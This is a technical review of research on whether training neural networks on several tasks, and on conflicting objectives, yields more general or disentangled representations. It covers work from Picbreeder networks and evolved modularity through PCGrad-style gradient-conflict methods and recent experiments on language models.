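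*Gradient Starvation* proposed a fix that still trains on a single task. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared output scores, which prevents the easy feature from dominating. This penalty has the same form as the logit penalty that made features less transferable in Kornblith and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible because a penalty can make a network use more of the features that predict its training labels while the network still discards information that isn't needed to predict them.

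### The same picture from two kinds of network

Kumar and colleagues argue that training on a single objective harms how a network organizes its features as well as which features it learns. They call a representation "fractured" when separate parts of the network each handle a piece of what should be one concept, and "entangled" when things that should be independent affect each other. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training on a fixed objective tends to produce both faults, even in a network whose outputs are perfect.

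Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and received a new generation with random changes. A small network generated each image by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Because each network draws only one image, researchers can also display each neuron's activity across all pixels as an image and see how the picture forms layer by layer.

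Kumar and colleagues took three evolved networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They rearranged each into standard layers without changing what it computes, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained this copy by gradient descent to draw the same picture. The copies' pictures looked almost identical to the originals. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and particular neurons correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the output, where irregular patterns combine to produce it.

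The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved networks, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth, make it wink, or swing the apple's stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, every weight they varied produced meaningless distortions. The contrast remained when Kumar and colleagues looked along other directions in the activity and changed many weights at once. They ran these checks because the trained network could have had tidy features that lie along combinations of neurons, which a neuron-by-neuron view would miss.

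*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the finding in causal terms: two representations can be equivalent on observed data but differ under intervention. But the experiment could not test whether the trained networks generalize worse, because the training data included every pixel of the picture, leaving no new inputs.

It also cannot establish that the single objective is the cause. There are only three pictures, all selected by people from a vast number of possibilities, and the networks are tiny. The evolved networks started small, changed by random mutation, and reached the skull through earlier pictures that were already symmetric. Kumar and colleagues cite one partial control, a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley that used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm but gave it a Picbreeder image as a fixed target. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections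 than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target is the cause. However, the experiment also took away the human selectors' taste for symmetry, which could have contributed to the difference.

For large language models the evidence is weaker still. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for the two sums. GPT-4 could do both, but they acknowledge that they can't tell whether its procedures had merged or it had just learned more cases. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a reason for optimism about transformers, the architecture behind most language models. If the parts of a situation are independent, a network can represent each along its own directions, so ten parts with three states each would need only 20 dimensions instead of 59,049.

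### Can gradient descent find the better features?

Two follow-ups from 2026 show that it sometimes can, even with a single picture to draw. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the wiring pattern of an evolved network, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent. With the right settings, many of its intermediate features became symmetric. In other networks, they repeatedly removed neurons whose activity nearly duplicated that of others in the same layer and then resumed training. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more regular features. Standard pruning methods did not produce this improvement when they left the same number of weights.

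Do and colleagues scored each network by the share of its weights that they could disturb without making the picture unrecognizable to an AI model. The score peaked at a number of layers that differed between pictures, and fell quickly with more or fewer layers. The objective was the same throughout, so at least part of the disorder comes from the architecture rather than from having only one objective.

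Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added an objective instead. Alongside the main network they trained a small one that tries to compress the main network's activity and reconstruct it. The main network then minimizes

$$L_{task} + \lambda L_{aux}$$

where $L_{aux}$ is the reconstruction error and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the second term rewards regularity. The best butterfly networks trained this way had many more symmetric features, though results varied with the random starting weights. They also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately, a sign that the two objectives were in conflict.

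Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether regular features help with unseen inputs. They trained small transformers on half of the 9,312 problems in division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Such networks first memorize the training problems and solve the rest only much later, often suddenly. This delay is known as grokking.

| Training | Median steps to 99% on unseen problems | Runs that got there |
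|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Task loss and weight decay | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Task loss, weight decay and the best compression objective | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |

On this task, a single objective eventually produced a general solution, and the extra objectives mainly reduced the number of training steps needed. The step counts don't include the computation used to train the second network.

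The details of the extra objective mattered a lot. In the fastest version, the compressing network learned only from the activity it already reconstructed best, which kept discouraging irregular patterns. When it learned from all the activity, the median rose to 38,000 steps. When it kept its random starting weights, only one run in eight succeeded within the 150,000-step limit. Sheppard and colleagues' second objective works because it directly rewards regularity, so their result doesn't imply that an arbitrary conflicting objective would help.

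### Goals that change but share parts

Picbreeder also differs from conventional training in that its users had no common target and often changed their minds about what they were breeding. Older research on why evolution so often produces modular biological networks examined the effect of changing goals more directly. A modular network consists of groups of units with many connections inside each group and few between groups.

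In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved simulated networks under goals that kept changing but always combined the same subproblems. For example, one goal for a circuit with four inputs is to detect whether exactly one of the first two is on *and* exactly one of the last two is on. The next goal replaces "and" with "or". The two goals require opposite answers for half of all inputs, but both need the same two comparisons. Networks evolved under such alternating goals developed separate modules for the subproblems, while networks evolved under a fixed goal were not modular.

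Alternating between goals lets a network meet one at a time. If the goals truly conflicted and both applied at once without a cue, the network would have to compromise. Alternation also favours networks that a few mutations can switch from one goal to the other, and separate modules make switching easier. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) reproduced the effect in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, using a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

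Goals that varied at random did not produce modules, and modularity declined once the goals stopped varying, according to *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), a review of this work. This is some of the clearest evidence that shared structure matters more than variety or conflict. But even shared structure may not be enough. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* alternated the targets of simulated gene networks and found no increase in modularity under any combination of settings, including when only half of each target changed.

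Modules can also form without changing goals. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) lists several other methods that have produced them in simulations, including a penalty for each connection. Penalizing connections does work with gradient descent too. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), networks trained by reinforcement learning to navigate a grid developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement as the researchers strengthened a penalty that encourages sparse connections. Performance collapsed once the penalty passed a certain strength.

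There is still little evidence that alternating goals have the same effect under gradient descent. One reason to doubt it is that evolution selects the networks that adapt fastest after each switch, while ordinary gradient descent only lowers the current loss. Multi-task training usually covers all tasks at once, with a separate output for each, so the goals never switch. Any claim that it improves disentanglement therefore needs separate evidence.

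## Do networks trained on several tasks form more general representations?

The cleanest tests use synthetic data. Researchers generate every input from a few numbers they choose, called latent variables, such as an object's size and position. The network receives only a scrambled version of these numbers and trains on one task or several. Because the researchers know the true values, they can measure how much of the underlying structure the network recovers as they add tasks.

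### Locating a point from yes-or-no questions

In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) trained networks to classify points. In the simplest version, a point has two coordinates, each between −0.5 and 0.5. The network receives 20 noisy readings of the point in sequence, each mixed into 40 numbers by a fixed random network. It then has to identify which side of several straight lines the point lies on. Each line is a separate task with its own output. If the coordinates stood for amounts of food and water, a line could separate the offers an animal should take from the rest, and its slope would depend on how hungry or thirsty the animal was.

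The main theorem assumes that the network answers optimally, meaning that each output equals the true probability, given the readings, that the point is on the line's positive side. It also assumes that the readings are noisy and that there are at least as many independent tasks as latent dimensions. Under those conditions, the network's outputs are enough to work out the best available estimate of the point.

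The proof starts by turning confidence into distance. After $t$ readings with noise $\sigma$, the best estimate is the average reading, and its error in any direction has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$. If the estimate lies at a distance $k$ from a line, counted as negative on the far side, the probability that the true point is on the positive side is

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{k\sqrt{t}}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{t}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

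where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer of 50% puts the estimate exactly on the line, and a more confident answer puts it further away.

Each distance then confines the estimate to a line parallel to the decision line, and two such lines cross at a single point unless they are parallel to each other. With noise of 0.2 and 16 readings, $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$ is 0.05, and two answers might give:

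| Question | Answer | Distance from the line | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is $x_1 > 0$? | 97.7% yes | 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 | $x_1 = 0.10$ |
| Is $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 > 0.25$? | 84.1% yes | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 | $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 = 0.30$ |

Putting $x_1 = 0.10$ into the last equation gives $x_2 = 0.30$, so the estimate is the point (0.10, 0.30). A phone can find its position in much the same way from its distances to several masts. In general, the estimate $\mu$ solves

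$$C\mu = k + b$$

where each row of $C$ is the direction perpendicular to one decision line, and $b$ lists the lines' offsets. The solution is unique if the rows span the latent space, which takes at least as many tasks as dimensions.

Tasks beyond that minimum help an imperfect network because errors in its answers partly average out. But a task that is the exact opposite of another adds nothing, since its answer is one minus the other's. The same is true under the diversity condition of Tripuraneni and colleagues.

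The noise is essential because without it, an optimal network's outputs would be completely certain. They would show which side of each line the point was on, but not how far it was from the line. Six lines divide the plane into at most 22 regions, and the network would not need to represent where in a region the point was.

The theorem also shows that the coordinates are linearly accessible. Each output applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to a weighted sum of the hidden activity. Because the sigmoid is close in shape to $\Phi$, $\Phi^{-1}$ nearly cancels it, so each distance is approximately a weighted sum of the hidden activity. As the number of random lines grows, the coordinates come to lie along perpendicular directions.

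This guarantees that some linear readout works across the whole space. But a readout fitted to one part of the space may not work elsewhere, because the hidden layer may also carry other information. Training also isn't guaranteed to produce near-optimal answers.

### Does it work in trained networks?

Vafidis and colleagues tested both points with recurrent networks of 64 units. They froze each trained network, fitted a linear decoder to its activity for points in three quarters of the square, and used it to predict the coordinates of points in the remaining quarter. This is a stricter test than an ordinary linear probe. With 24 tasks, the decoder explained 96% of the variance in the unseen quarter, against 97% when it had trained on all four. The noise in the readings limits any decoder to

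$$1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{t \times \text{variance of a coordinate}} = 1 - \frac{0.04}{20 \times 1/12} \approx 97.6\%$$

so the networks came close to the best possible result.

The network had trained on the whole square, so the unseen quarter was new only to the decoder. Another experiment comes closer to testing the network itself on unfamiliar inputs. Vafidis and colleagues correlated the two coordinates during training, so nearly all the points lay close to a diagonal, and then tested on the whole square. Accuracy stayed high up to a correlation of about 0.97 and fell sharply only when the correlation was perfect.

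The number of tasks mattered roughly as the theorem predicts. Decoders generalized badly when there were fewer tasks than latent dimensions, and improved once the numbers matched. Small one-layer transformers became almost perfect at that point, while recurrent networks improved more gradually in worlds with many dimensions. For both, the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, rather than exponentially like the number of regions in the space.

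More noise in training could substitute for more tasks. With extra noise, networks classified the training points less accurately but formed better representations, and networks trained on three tasks with heavy noise did as well as those trained on twelve with ordinary noise. Noise changes the data, so training on more tasks is only one way to get general features.

In all these experiments, the network answers every question about every point. Vafidis and colleagues also trained networks to answer one question at a time through a single output, with a cue indicating which one. The questions were whether $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ and whether their sum exceeds zero, and their answers conflict for half of all points. The networks developed a separate structure for each question, and a decoder could no longer recover the two coordinates.

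Alternating between tasks probably did not make the representation less general. When networks alternated between batches of straight-line and curved-line tasks, answering all the questions of one kind at once, the decoder still explained 94% of the variance in the unseen quarter. Having to give conflicting answers through one output may have made the representation less general instead, much as Flesch and colleagues' networks with small initial weights suppressed whichever coordinate was irrelevant. But the comparison used only two tasks, fewer than recurrent networks need for their best results.

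### Which tasks help?

Earlier experiments give a better idea of which tasks matter. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) used five latent variables and ordinary feedforward networks. They scrambled the variables into a pattern of activity in which any one input activated only about 4% of units. Their tasks, like those of Vafidis and colleagues, divided the latent space with random flat boundaries.

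A network trained on one task collapsed its representation almost onto a single dimension, keeping little except the answer. To measure generality, Johnston and Fusi trained a linear classifier on a new task using one half of the latent space and tested it on the other half. They also did the same with a linear decoder for the exact value of a variable, which is harder. The table gives the number of training tasks needed to pass a threshold on each test:

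| Training | 90% accuracy on a new classification | 80% of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Every example has a label for every task | 8 tasks | 9 tasks |
| Every example has a label for only one task | 11 tasks | 14 tasks |
| Each task applies to only part of the space | 14 tasks | 14 tasks |

In the middle row, each example had only one label, and general features still emerged, although they took more tasks. This helps separate the effect of task variety from the effect of extra labels. Ten tasks normally bring ten times as many labels per example, which alone might explain the better features.

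But varied tasks were not enough by themselves. Johnston and Fusi also divided the latent space into a grid of at least 32 cells and randomly assigned each cell to one of two categories. The answers to any two such tasks are almost unrelated, so grid tasks are more varied than tasks defined by flat boundaries. Yet networks trained only on grid tasks did not recover the latent variables, because knowing those variables helps little in memorizing an arbitrary pattern. Similarly, randomly varying goals had failed to produce modules in simulated evolution.

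Networks trained on 15 flat-boundary tasks still formed a strongly general representation when they also learned more than 45 grid tasks. Johnston and Fusi explain that the flat-boundary tasks all use one set of features, while each grid task adds only a small component of its own.

Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-task Learning*, extended the comparison to images. They used three collections of simple pictures in which they knew every factor, such as an object's shape, size and position. Ten random networks turned each picture's factors into ten numbers, and each task was to predict one of these numbers. A shared encoder trained on all ten tasks scored higher on most disentanglement measures than encoders trained on a single task.

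The size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure. The FactorVAE score measures how reliably the unit that varies least when one factor is held fixed identifies that factor. On the Shapes3D pictures, this score averaged 0.27 for single-task encoders and 0.59 for the multi-task encoder. The mutual information gap measures how much more the most informative unit reveals about a factor than the second most informative unit. It rose from about 0.01 to between 0.04 and 0.08, on a scale that goes up to 1. Both scores are based on individual units, so they can be low even when a representation keeps factors perfectly separate along directions that combine several units. Vafidis and colleagues found units that mix factors in their own networks, and argue that researchers should not require one unit per factor.

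A more direct sign of generality is how well another network can reconstruct the image from the encoder's frozen features. On Shapes3D, the reconstruction error was 0.008 with the multi-task encoder, 0.082 with a single-task encoder, and 0.044 with an untrained encoder. Training on one task had removed information that the untrained encoder's random weights preserved.

It is less clear whether the disentanglement itself was useful. Maziarka and colleagues also trained task heads on frozen features from three kinds of autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input. The kind that scored best on most disentanglement measures did not produce the most accurate heads on any of the three datasets.

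### A map learned from geometry questions

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* uses a flat map of the world instead of points in a square. The latent variables are the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Each city has a random ID number, and six-layer transformers learn to answer geometry questions about these IDs without being given any coordinates. The questions cover seven tasks: the distance between two cities, the compass direction from one to the other, the angle at one of three cities, the area of a triangle, the perimeter of a polygon, whether a city lies inside a polygon, and whether two line segments cross.

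A linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from networks trained on any single task except crossing, which no network learned when trained on it alone. But the shape of the representation varied with the task. Training on distances arranged the cities along threads, training on angles spread them over a sheet, and training on compass directions broke them into clusters. CKA similarity between networks trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48.

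Among networks trained on two tasks each, every pair of task combinations scored above 0.84, including those with no task in common. For networks with no shared tasks, the average levelled off at about 0.85 with two or three tasks each. This supports the multitask scaling hypothesis, at least within one architecture. All the networks had the same width and depth, so the rise in scores can't come from the size effect that Gröger and colleagues corrected for. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the map was recognizable in the directions of greatest variation, without any probe. The crossing task became learnable when trained alongside another task, possibly because the other task supplied the coordinates.

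The variety of tasks may not have caused all of this convergence. Every network trained on 42 million examples in total, counting repeats, but each task added a million distinct examples. A one-task network trained on the same million examples 42 times, while a two-task network trained on two million examples 21 times. Training a one-task network on two million distinct examples would show how much of the convergence comes from the additional data.

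### Why a compatible task can still do damage

The map experiment also tests whether such a representation is easy to extend. It adds 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, collectively called Atlantis, and fine-tunes the seven-task network on questions about them. If the network uses one stored map for all seven tasks, learning the new cities' locations from one kind of question should let it answer the other six kinds.

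Sometimes it did. Fine-tuning on angles improved the network's answers about Atlantis on every task. Fine-tuning on distances improved only its answers about distances.

More surprisingly, for several of the 21 possible pairs of tasks, a network fine-tuned on both did clearly worse on some questions than the better of the two networks fine-tuned on one. All of these pairs included the distance task. The answers got worse even though the second task added correct information about the new cities. In these networks, a linear probe trained on the old cities also located the new ones with errors nearly ten times as large as when fine-tuning left out distances. The Atlantis cities' position in the ocean was not the problem, since a network that had them in its training data from the start placed them as accurately as any others.

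*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* calls a task divergent if networks trained on it alone have representations unlike those of networks trained on other tasks. Of the seven tasks, only distance is divergent by this definition. The paper proposes that gradients from the distance task store the new cities in directions that the other tasks don't use, even though the network uses a shared map to answer questions about old cities.

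This is interference, because training on distances made other answers worse than they would otherwise have been. It is not a true trade-off, since all the answers come from the same coordinates and one network had already learned all seven tasks. Gradient conflict could be involved, but divergence is defined by the similarity between separately trained networks, not by the angle between gradients. Two tasks could have very different representations and still have gradients at right angles, in which case neither would directly oppose the other.

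The evidence that divergence causes the damage is also weak. Similarity between single-task networks only loosely predicted which tasks would help one another in fine-tuning, and the paper describes the link as correlational. The damage is still a problem for the hypothesis, because this network had trained on many tasks and had a tidy map that agreed with other networks' maps, yet a small amount of further training on accurate data did not make proper use of it.

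### Two tasks that do better apart

In the experiments described so far, adding tasks made the initial representation more general. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, found the opposite when they combined recognizing an object with judging the camera's viewing angle, two tasks that seem well suited to being learned together.

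One of Madan and colleagues' datasets contains realistic computer-generated street scenes with five car models, each seen from five ranges of angles. They excluded five of the 25 combinations from training, chosen so that each model and each range of angles appeared in exactly one excluded combination. For example, a network might be trained on a Ford Thunderbird from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer from the side, and then have to identify a Thunderbird from the side. Madan and colleagues compared a network that had a shared encoder for both tasks to two separate networks that each learned one task from the same images.

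The shared network did as well as the separate networks, or slightly better, on new images of familiar combinations, but the separate networks did far better on unfamiliar combinations. They were also better at each task individually, so the shared network was not just gaining accuracy on one task by losing it on the other.

The result held under many checks. Separate networks have twice as many neurons in total as the shared network, but they still did better when they had only an eighth as many. The more layers the two tasks shared, the worse the network did. Neither the order in which the shared network learned the tasks nor the number of training images changed the outcome. Madan and colleagues repeated the comparison with five standard architectures and on six datasets, including photographs of toy vehicles and handwritten digits in different positions.

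They explain the result by what each task needs to ignore. A neuron that helps to recognize a Thunderbird should respond equally from every angle, while one that helps to judge the angle should respond equally to every car. Their measure of this is a specialization score,

$$\sqrt{\text{selectivity} \times \text{invariance}}$$

For a neuron that responds to car models, selectivity compares its response to the model that activates it most with its response to the others. Invariance is one minus the range of its responses to that model across viewing angles. A neuron with a selectivity of 0.5 has a combined score of 0.67 if its response varies by 0.1 across angles, but 0.32 if it varies by 0.8. In the shared networks, about half the neurons were more specialized for one task and half for the other, though less so than neurons in the separate networks. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that this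 evidence is correlational.

Missing combinations might add to the problem. If each car model appears in training from only two of the five angles, recognizing the car model narrows the angle down to two. A shared encoder has to identify the car model anyway, so the angle head can easily use this misleading clue. A network trained only to classify angles is less likely to encode the car model.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues. Their networks trained on points from all over the square, and most of their tasks depended on both coordinates, so preserving both was useful for nearly every answer. Madan and colleagues used only two tasks, each of which depends on one factor and is best solved by ignoring the other. They also withheld whole combinations from the network's training, whereas Vafidis and colleagues mostly withheld them only from the decoder. This makes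 the test by Madan and colleagues harder and closer to what people want from a deployed system, and in it, training on one objective at a time gave the more robust result.

Making the data more varied, by training on more combinations with the same number of images, did improve accuracy on unfamiliar combinations in both kinds of network, although it slightly reduced accuracy on familiar ones. The improvement remained when the researchers added combinations in order of increasing distance from the test angles, so it did not depend on the training images becoming more like the test images.

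### From small networks to large ones

These experiments vary the number of tasks and how much of the latent space the tasks cover, but seldom how much the tasks conflict. The single-output networks of Vafidis and colleagues had to give conflicting answers, but they also had a cue and answered fewer questions about each point. Madan and colleagues varied how much the two tasks shared, while the tasks stayed the same. None of the experiments changes only the amount of conflict, as a comparison between a rule and its exact reverse would. The reported benefits are therefore evidence for adding tasks that reveal different parts of a shared structure, but they do not show whether conflict between those tasks helps.

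The theorem has no size limit, but its conditions are hard to check outside an artificial world. Nobody has a list of the latent variables behind ordinary text, so we can't tell whether a language model has enough independent tasks to recover them. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that predicting words fits their framework, because each prediction draws on the same underlying meaning, and that this may help explain why language models develop concepts that people recognize. They don't test this experimentally, and they list as a limitation their assumption that the world splits neatly into separate factors.

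Madan and colleagues' networks were small, but their results are enough to refute the claim that sharing an encoder always improves robustness, even if larger networks behave differently. The results can't establish how often sharing does harm in a model trained on thousands of tasks, and Madan and colleagues leave larger numbers of tasks to future work. The map experiment includes one check on size, in which a network with about four times as many parameters still had trouble with new cities when fine-tuning included distances. A simple shortage of capacity is therefore an unlikely explanation, though even the larger network was tiny compared with a modern language model.

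## Does conflict between tasks help or hurt?

The usual measure of gradient conflict is the cosine between two tasks' gradients,

$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}$$

which is negative when the gradients conflict. Most researchers who study conflict treat it as a fault, and they have invented a whole family of training methods to remove it. If conflict is as harmful as they suppose, these methods should clearly beat ordinary training. If conflict improves features, removing it should make networks generalize worse.

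### How PCGrad removes conflict

The best-known of these methods is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", by Yu and colleagues. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute every task's gradient separately.
2. Compare a task's gradient with those of the other tasks, one at a time and in random order. Wherever the cosine is negative, subtract the part that points against the other gradient: $g_1 \leftarrow g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2$.
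3. Do the same for every task, add up the results, and move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

Suppose that $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.5, 1)$. The cosine is about −0.45, which corresponds to an angle of 117 degrees. PCGrad replaces $g_1$ with $(0.8, 0.4)$, which is perpendicular to $g_2$, and replaces $g_2$ with $(0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to $g_1$. To first order, a small step reduces a task's loss in proportion to the product of that task's original gradient with the combined gradient:

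| Combined gradient | Improvement on task 1 | Improvement on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| PCGrad, (0.8, 1.4) | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The plain sum of the task gradients improves both tasks, so gradient conflict need not harm either of them. PCGrad looks better mainly because its step is 44% longer. Its direction is only about 3 degrees from that of the plain sum, so a higher learning rate would have the same effect.

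Conflict does more damage when one gradient is much larger. If $g_2$ is three times as long, the plain sum is $(-0.5, 3)$, and a step along it makes task 1 worse. PCGrad gives $(0.8, 3.4)$, which still improves both tasks. Cutting the weight of task 2 to a third would also work, because it restores the original example. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the tasks at each step. In the original example, its combined gradient is $1.5g_1 + 1.4g_2$.

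PCGrad can also stop too early. When two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, it reduces both to zero, even if one is much larger. The constant model in the two-case example would stay at whatever value between −1 and +1 it started from, whereas the plain sum would take it to the compromise at 0. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which introduced a rival method called CAGrad, notes that PCGrad needs the random order in step 2 to work well, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

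### Do these methods beat a plain sum?

Yu and colleagues reported large gains from PCGrad, including more than 30 percentage points in reinforcement learning on several tasks. Kurin and colleagues compared it and several similar methods with a plain sum of the losses. They tested on overlapping handwritten digits, 40 attributes of celebrities' faces, street scenes, and simulated robot tasks. They gave the plain sum the standard aids for training on one task, such as a penalty on large weights and, for the robot tasks, better scaling of rewards. No method then consistently beat the plain sum. On the faces, PCGrad took about 35 times as long to train.

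Kurin and colleagues suggest that the methods' earlier success came from reducing overfitting. Without any protection against overfitting, the plain sum quickly brought the training loss on every face attribute close to its minimum, so conflict was not stopping the network from learning the tasks. They also tested GradDrop, which randomly deletes parts of the gradients on which tasks disagree in sign. Deleting parts at random regardless of sign worked about as well, so the benefit probably came from the added noise.

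Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, also varied the weights. They trained models to translate from English into two languages at once. To find the best available trade-offs between the two losses, they varied the share of French from 10% to 90% and tried six learning rates for each share. For English into French and Chinese, which they chose because they expected strong interference, PCGrad and the other methods only reached trade-offs that plain weighted sums had already found.

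They also show that comparisons can mislead when researchers try only three widely spaced learning rates, as is common. The choice of those three changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. A new method can therefore seem better than the plain sum just because the plain sum was tested with an unlucky set of learning rates.

Objectives can compete on the training data without competing on new data. Xin and colleagues found a trade-off between French and Romanian on the training data but none on new sentences. French had 41 million training examples and Romanian only 610,000, so how well the model generalized depended mostly on how much it overfitted the Romanian. A weighting of about 30 to 70 was best for both languages. The conflict-reducing methods settled near equal weights and generalized significantly worse.

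### Does the amount of conflict predict generalization?

The disappointing record of these methods doesn't prove that conflict is harmless, since they may have failed to fix a real problem. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, studied conflict itself. They used six collections of tasks: clothing photographs, everyday objects, faces, street scenes, language understanding, and a mixture of digits, letters and clothing. In each, they compared networks trained on one task with networks that had a shared encoder and a separate head for each task.

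Their simplest experiment used FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes in ten categories. They split 50,000 training pictures in half, and classifying the first half was the target task. A second task used the other half, with either correct or shuffled labels. Training on the second task as well raised the target task's accuracy on new pictures when the second task's labels were correct, and lowered it when they were shuffled.

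The random labels changed which solution the network learned, not just how well it fit the target task. Mueller and colleagues found the difference in accuracy even when they compared the networks at the same training loss. The difference appeared while that loss was still over a thousand times its final value, and it lasted for the rest of training.

This experiment can't show whether conflict helps or hurts. The helpful second task is the same objective with twice as many pictures, so its benefit comes from more data. The random labels conflict with the target task, but they also contain no pattern to learn, so a network can fit them only by memorizing individual pictures. Conflict between two meaningful tasks might have a different effect.

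The other collections contain more realistic tasks. One of them, CIFAR-100, has 20 tasks, and each involves sorting pictures from one group, such as fish or flowers, into five classes. Joint training cut accuracy on fruit and vegetables by 8.8 points and on outdoor scenes by 5.1, but raised it on large herbivores by 3.9 and on fish by 3.5. Again, the differences appeared early and at equal training loss.

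Mueller and colleagues looked for an explanation in properties of training that researchers had previously linked to generalization. One is sharpness, which measures how much a small change to the parameters can raise the loss. On CIFAR-100, joint training led to sharper solutions for both the tasks it helped and the tasks it hurt. None of the other properties they measured distinguished the two groups either.

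They then varied the amount of conflict. They took three CIFAR-100 tasks in turn as the target and trained each alongside randomly chosen sets of 1, 4, 9 or 19 other tasks. To measure conflict, they used the cosine between the target's gradient and the sum of all the tasks' gradients, with a lower cosine counting as more conflict. The table gives the strength of the correlations, ignoring their direction:

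| Target task | Conflict and sharpness | Conflict and accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.59 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Vehicles | 0.83 | 0.21 (not significant) |
| Fish | 0.73 | 0.76 |

More conflict consistently went with sharper solutions, which people usually take as a bad sign. Conflict barely predicted accuracy for flowers and vehicles, but for fish, the task sets with the most conflict gave the best accuracy despite also giving the sharpest solutions. The fish result is the most encouraging one for the hypothesis in any of these experiments.

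But there is a simpler explanation. The measured cosines ran from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the target's gradient never pointed against the sum. They would also fall as tasks were added, even if no two tasks conflicted. If $K$ tasks have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, the cosine between any one of them and the sum is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}$$

which is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for twenty. The sets with the most "conflict" are therefore likely to be the largest sets, and each extra task also brings about 2,500 pictures of its own. The fish classifier may have benefited from more data and more variety. Comparing sets with the same number of tasks would be a better test. Even so, these results count against any simple rule that more conflict means worse generalization.

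### Evidence from language models

In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence that removing conflict helps. They fine-tuned four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the same conversations and reasoning problems in eight languages, treating each language as a task. They applied PCGrad, CAGrad and MGDA (which looks for a step that improves every task) to one block of parameters at a time. On every model, all three methods did better than ordinary fine-tuning with balanced languages, by 0.8 to 1.8 points on the eight languages and 0.9 to 2.7 points on five languages not in the fine-tuning data.

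The models did better on the five new languages after conflict between languages was removed. They should have done worse if that conflict had been making their features more general. But it isn't clear that removing conflict caused the improvement. The gradients of Llama 3, one of the four models, often conflicted, while those of the larger Qwen3 model mostly agreed. Both models gained almost the same amount, 1.3 and 1.2 points respectively, averaged over the three methods.

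Some of the gain came from preserving what the models already knew. On the five new languages, the smaller Qwen3 model scored 71.2 before fine-tuning, 68.1 after ordinary fine-tuning with balanced languages, and 70.8 with MGDA. Other ways of limiting overfitting might have worked just as well, which would fit Kurin and colleagues' explanation. Hoang and colleagues list only one learning rate for each family of models, so Xin and colleagues' objection about tuning may apply here too.

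Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, studied models that both interpret and create images, the other common setting for such methods. They trained small transformers, with about 3 to 7 million parameters, to answer questions about a grid of coloured cells and to draw such a grid from a description, with both tasks sharing all parameters. Across 63 training runs, conflict a quarter of the way through training had a correlation of only −0.20 with the final score, and the margin of error included zero.

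Jiang and colleagues also removed conflict directly, in stages, while keeping everything else the same. Removing all of it changed the average accuracy by 0.002, far less than the differences between random seeds. However, there was very little conflict to remove, because the two tasks' gradients were almost at right angles and their cosines fell below zero by an average of just 0.005. The experiment is good evidence that slight conflict doesn't matter, but it didn't test strong conflict.

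The effective rank of the network's activity, which measures how many directions the activity spreads over, was a better guide to the final score than the angles between gradients. Its correlation with the score was 0.70 across all saved stages of training, and 0.47 among runs that learned to draw well. This suggests that researchers would do better to examine the representation, though both correlations may partly reflect networks improving as training goes on.

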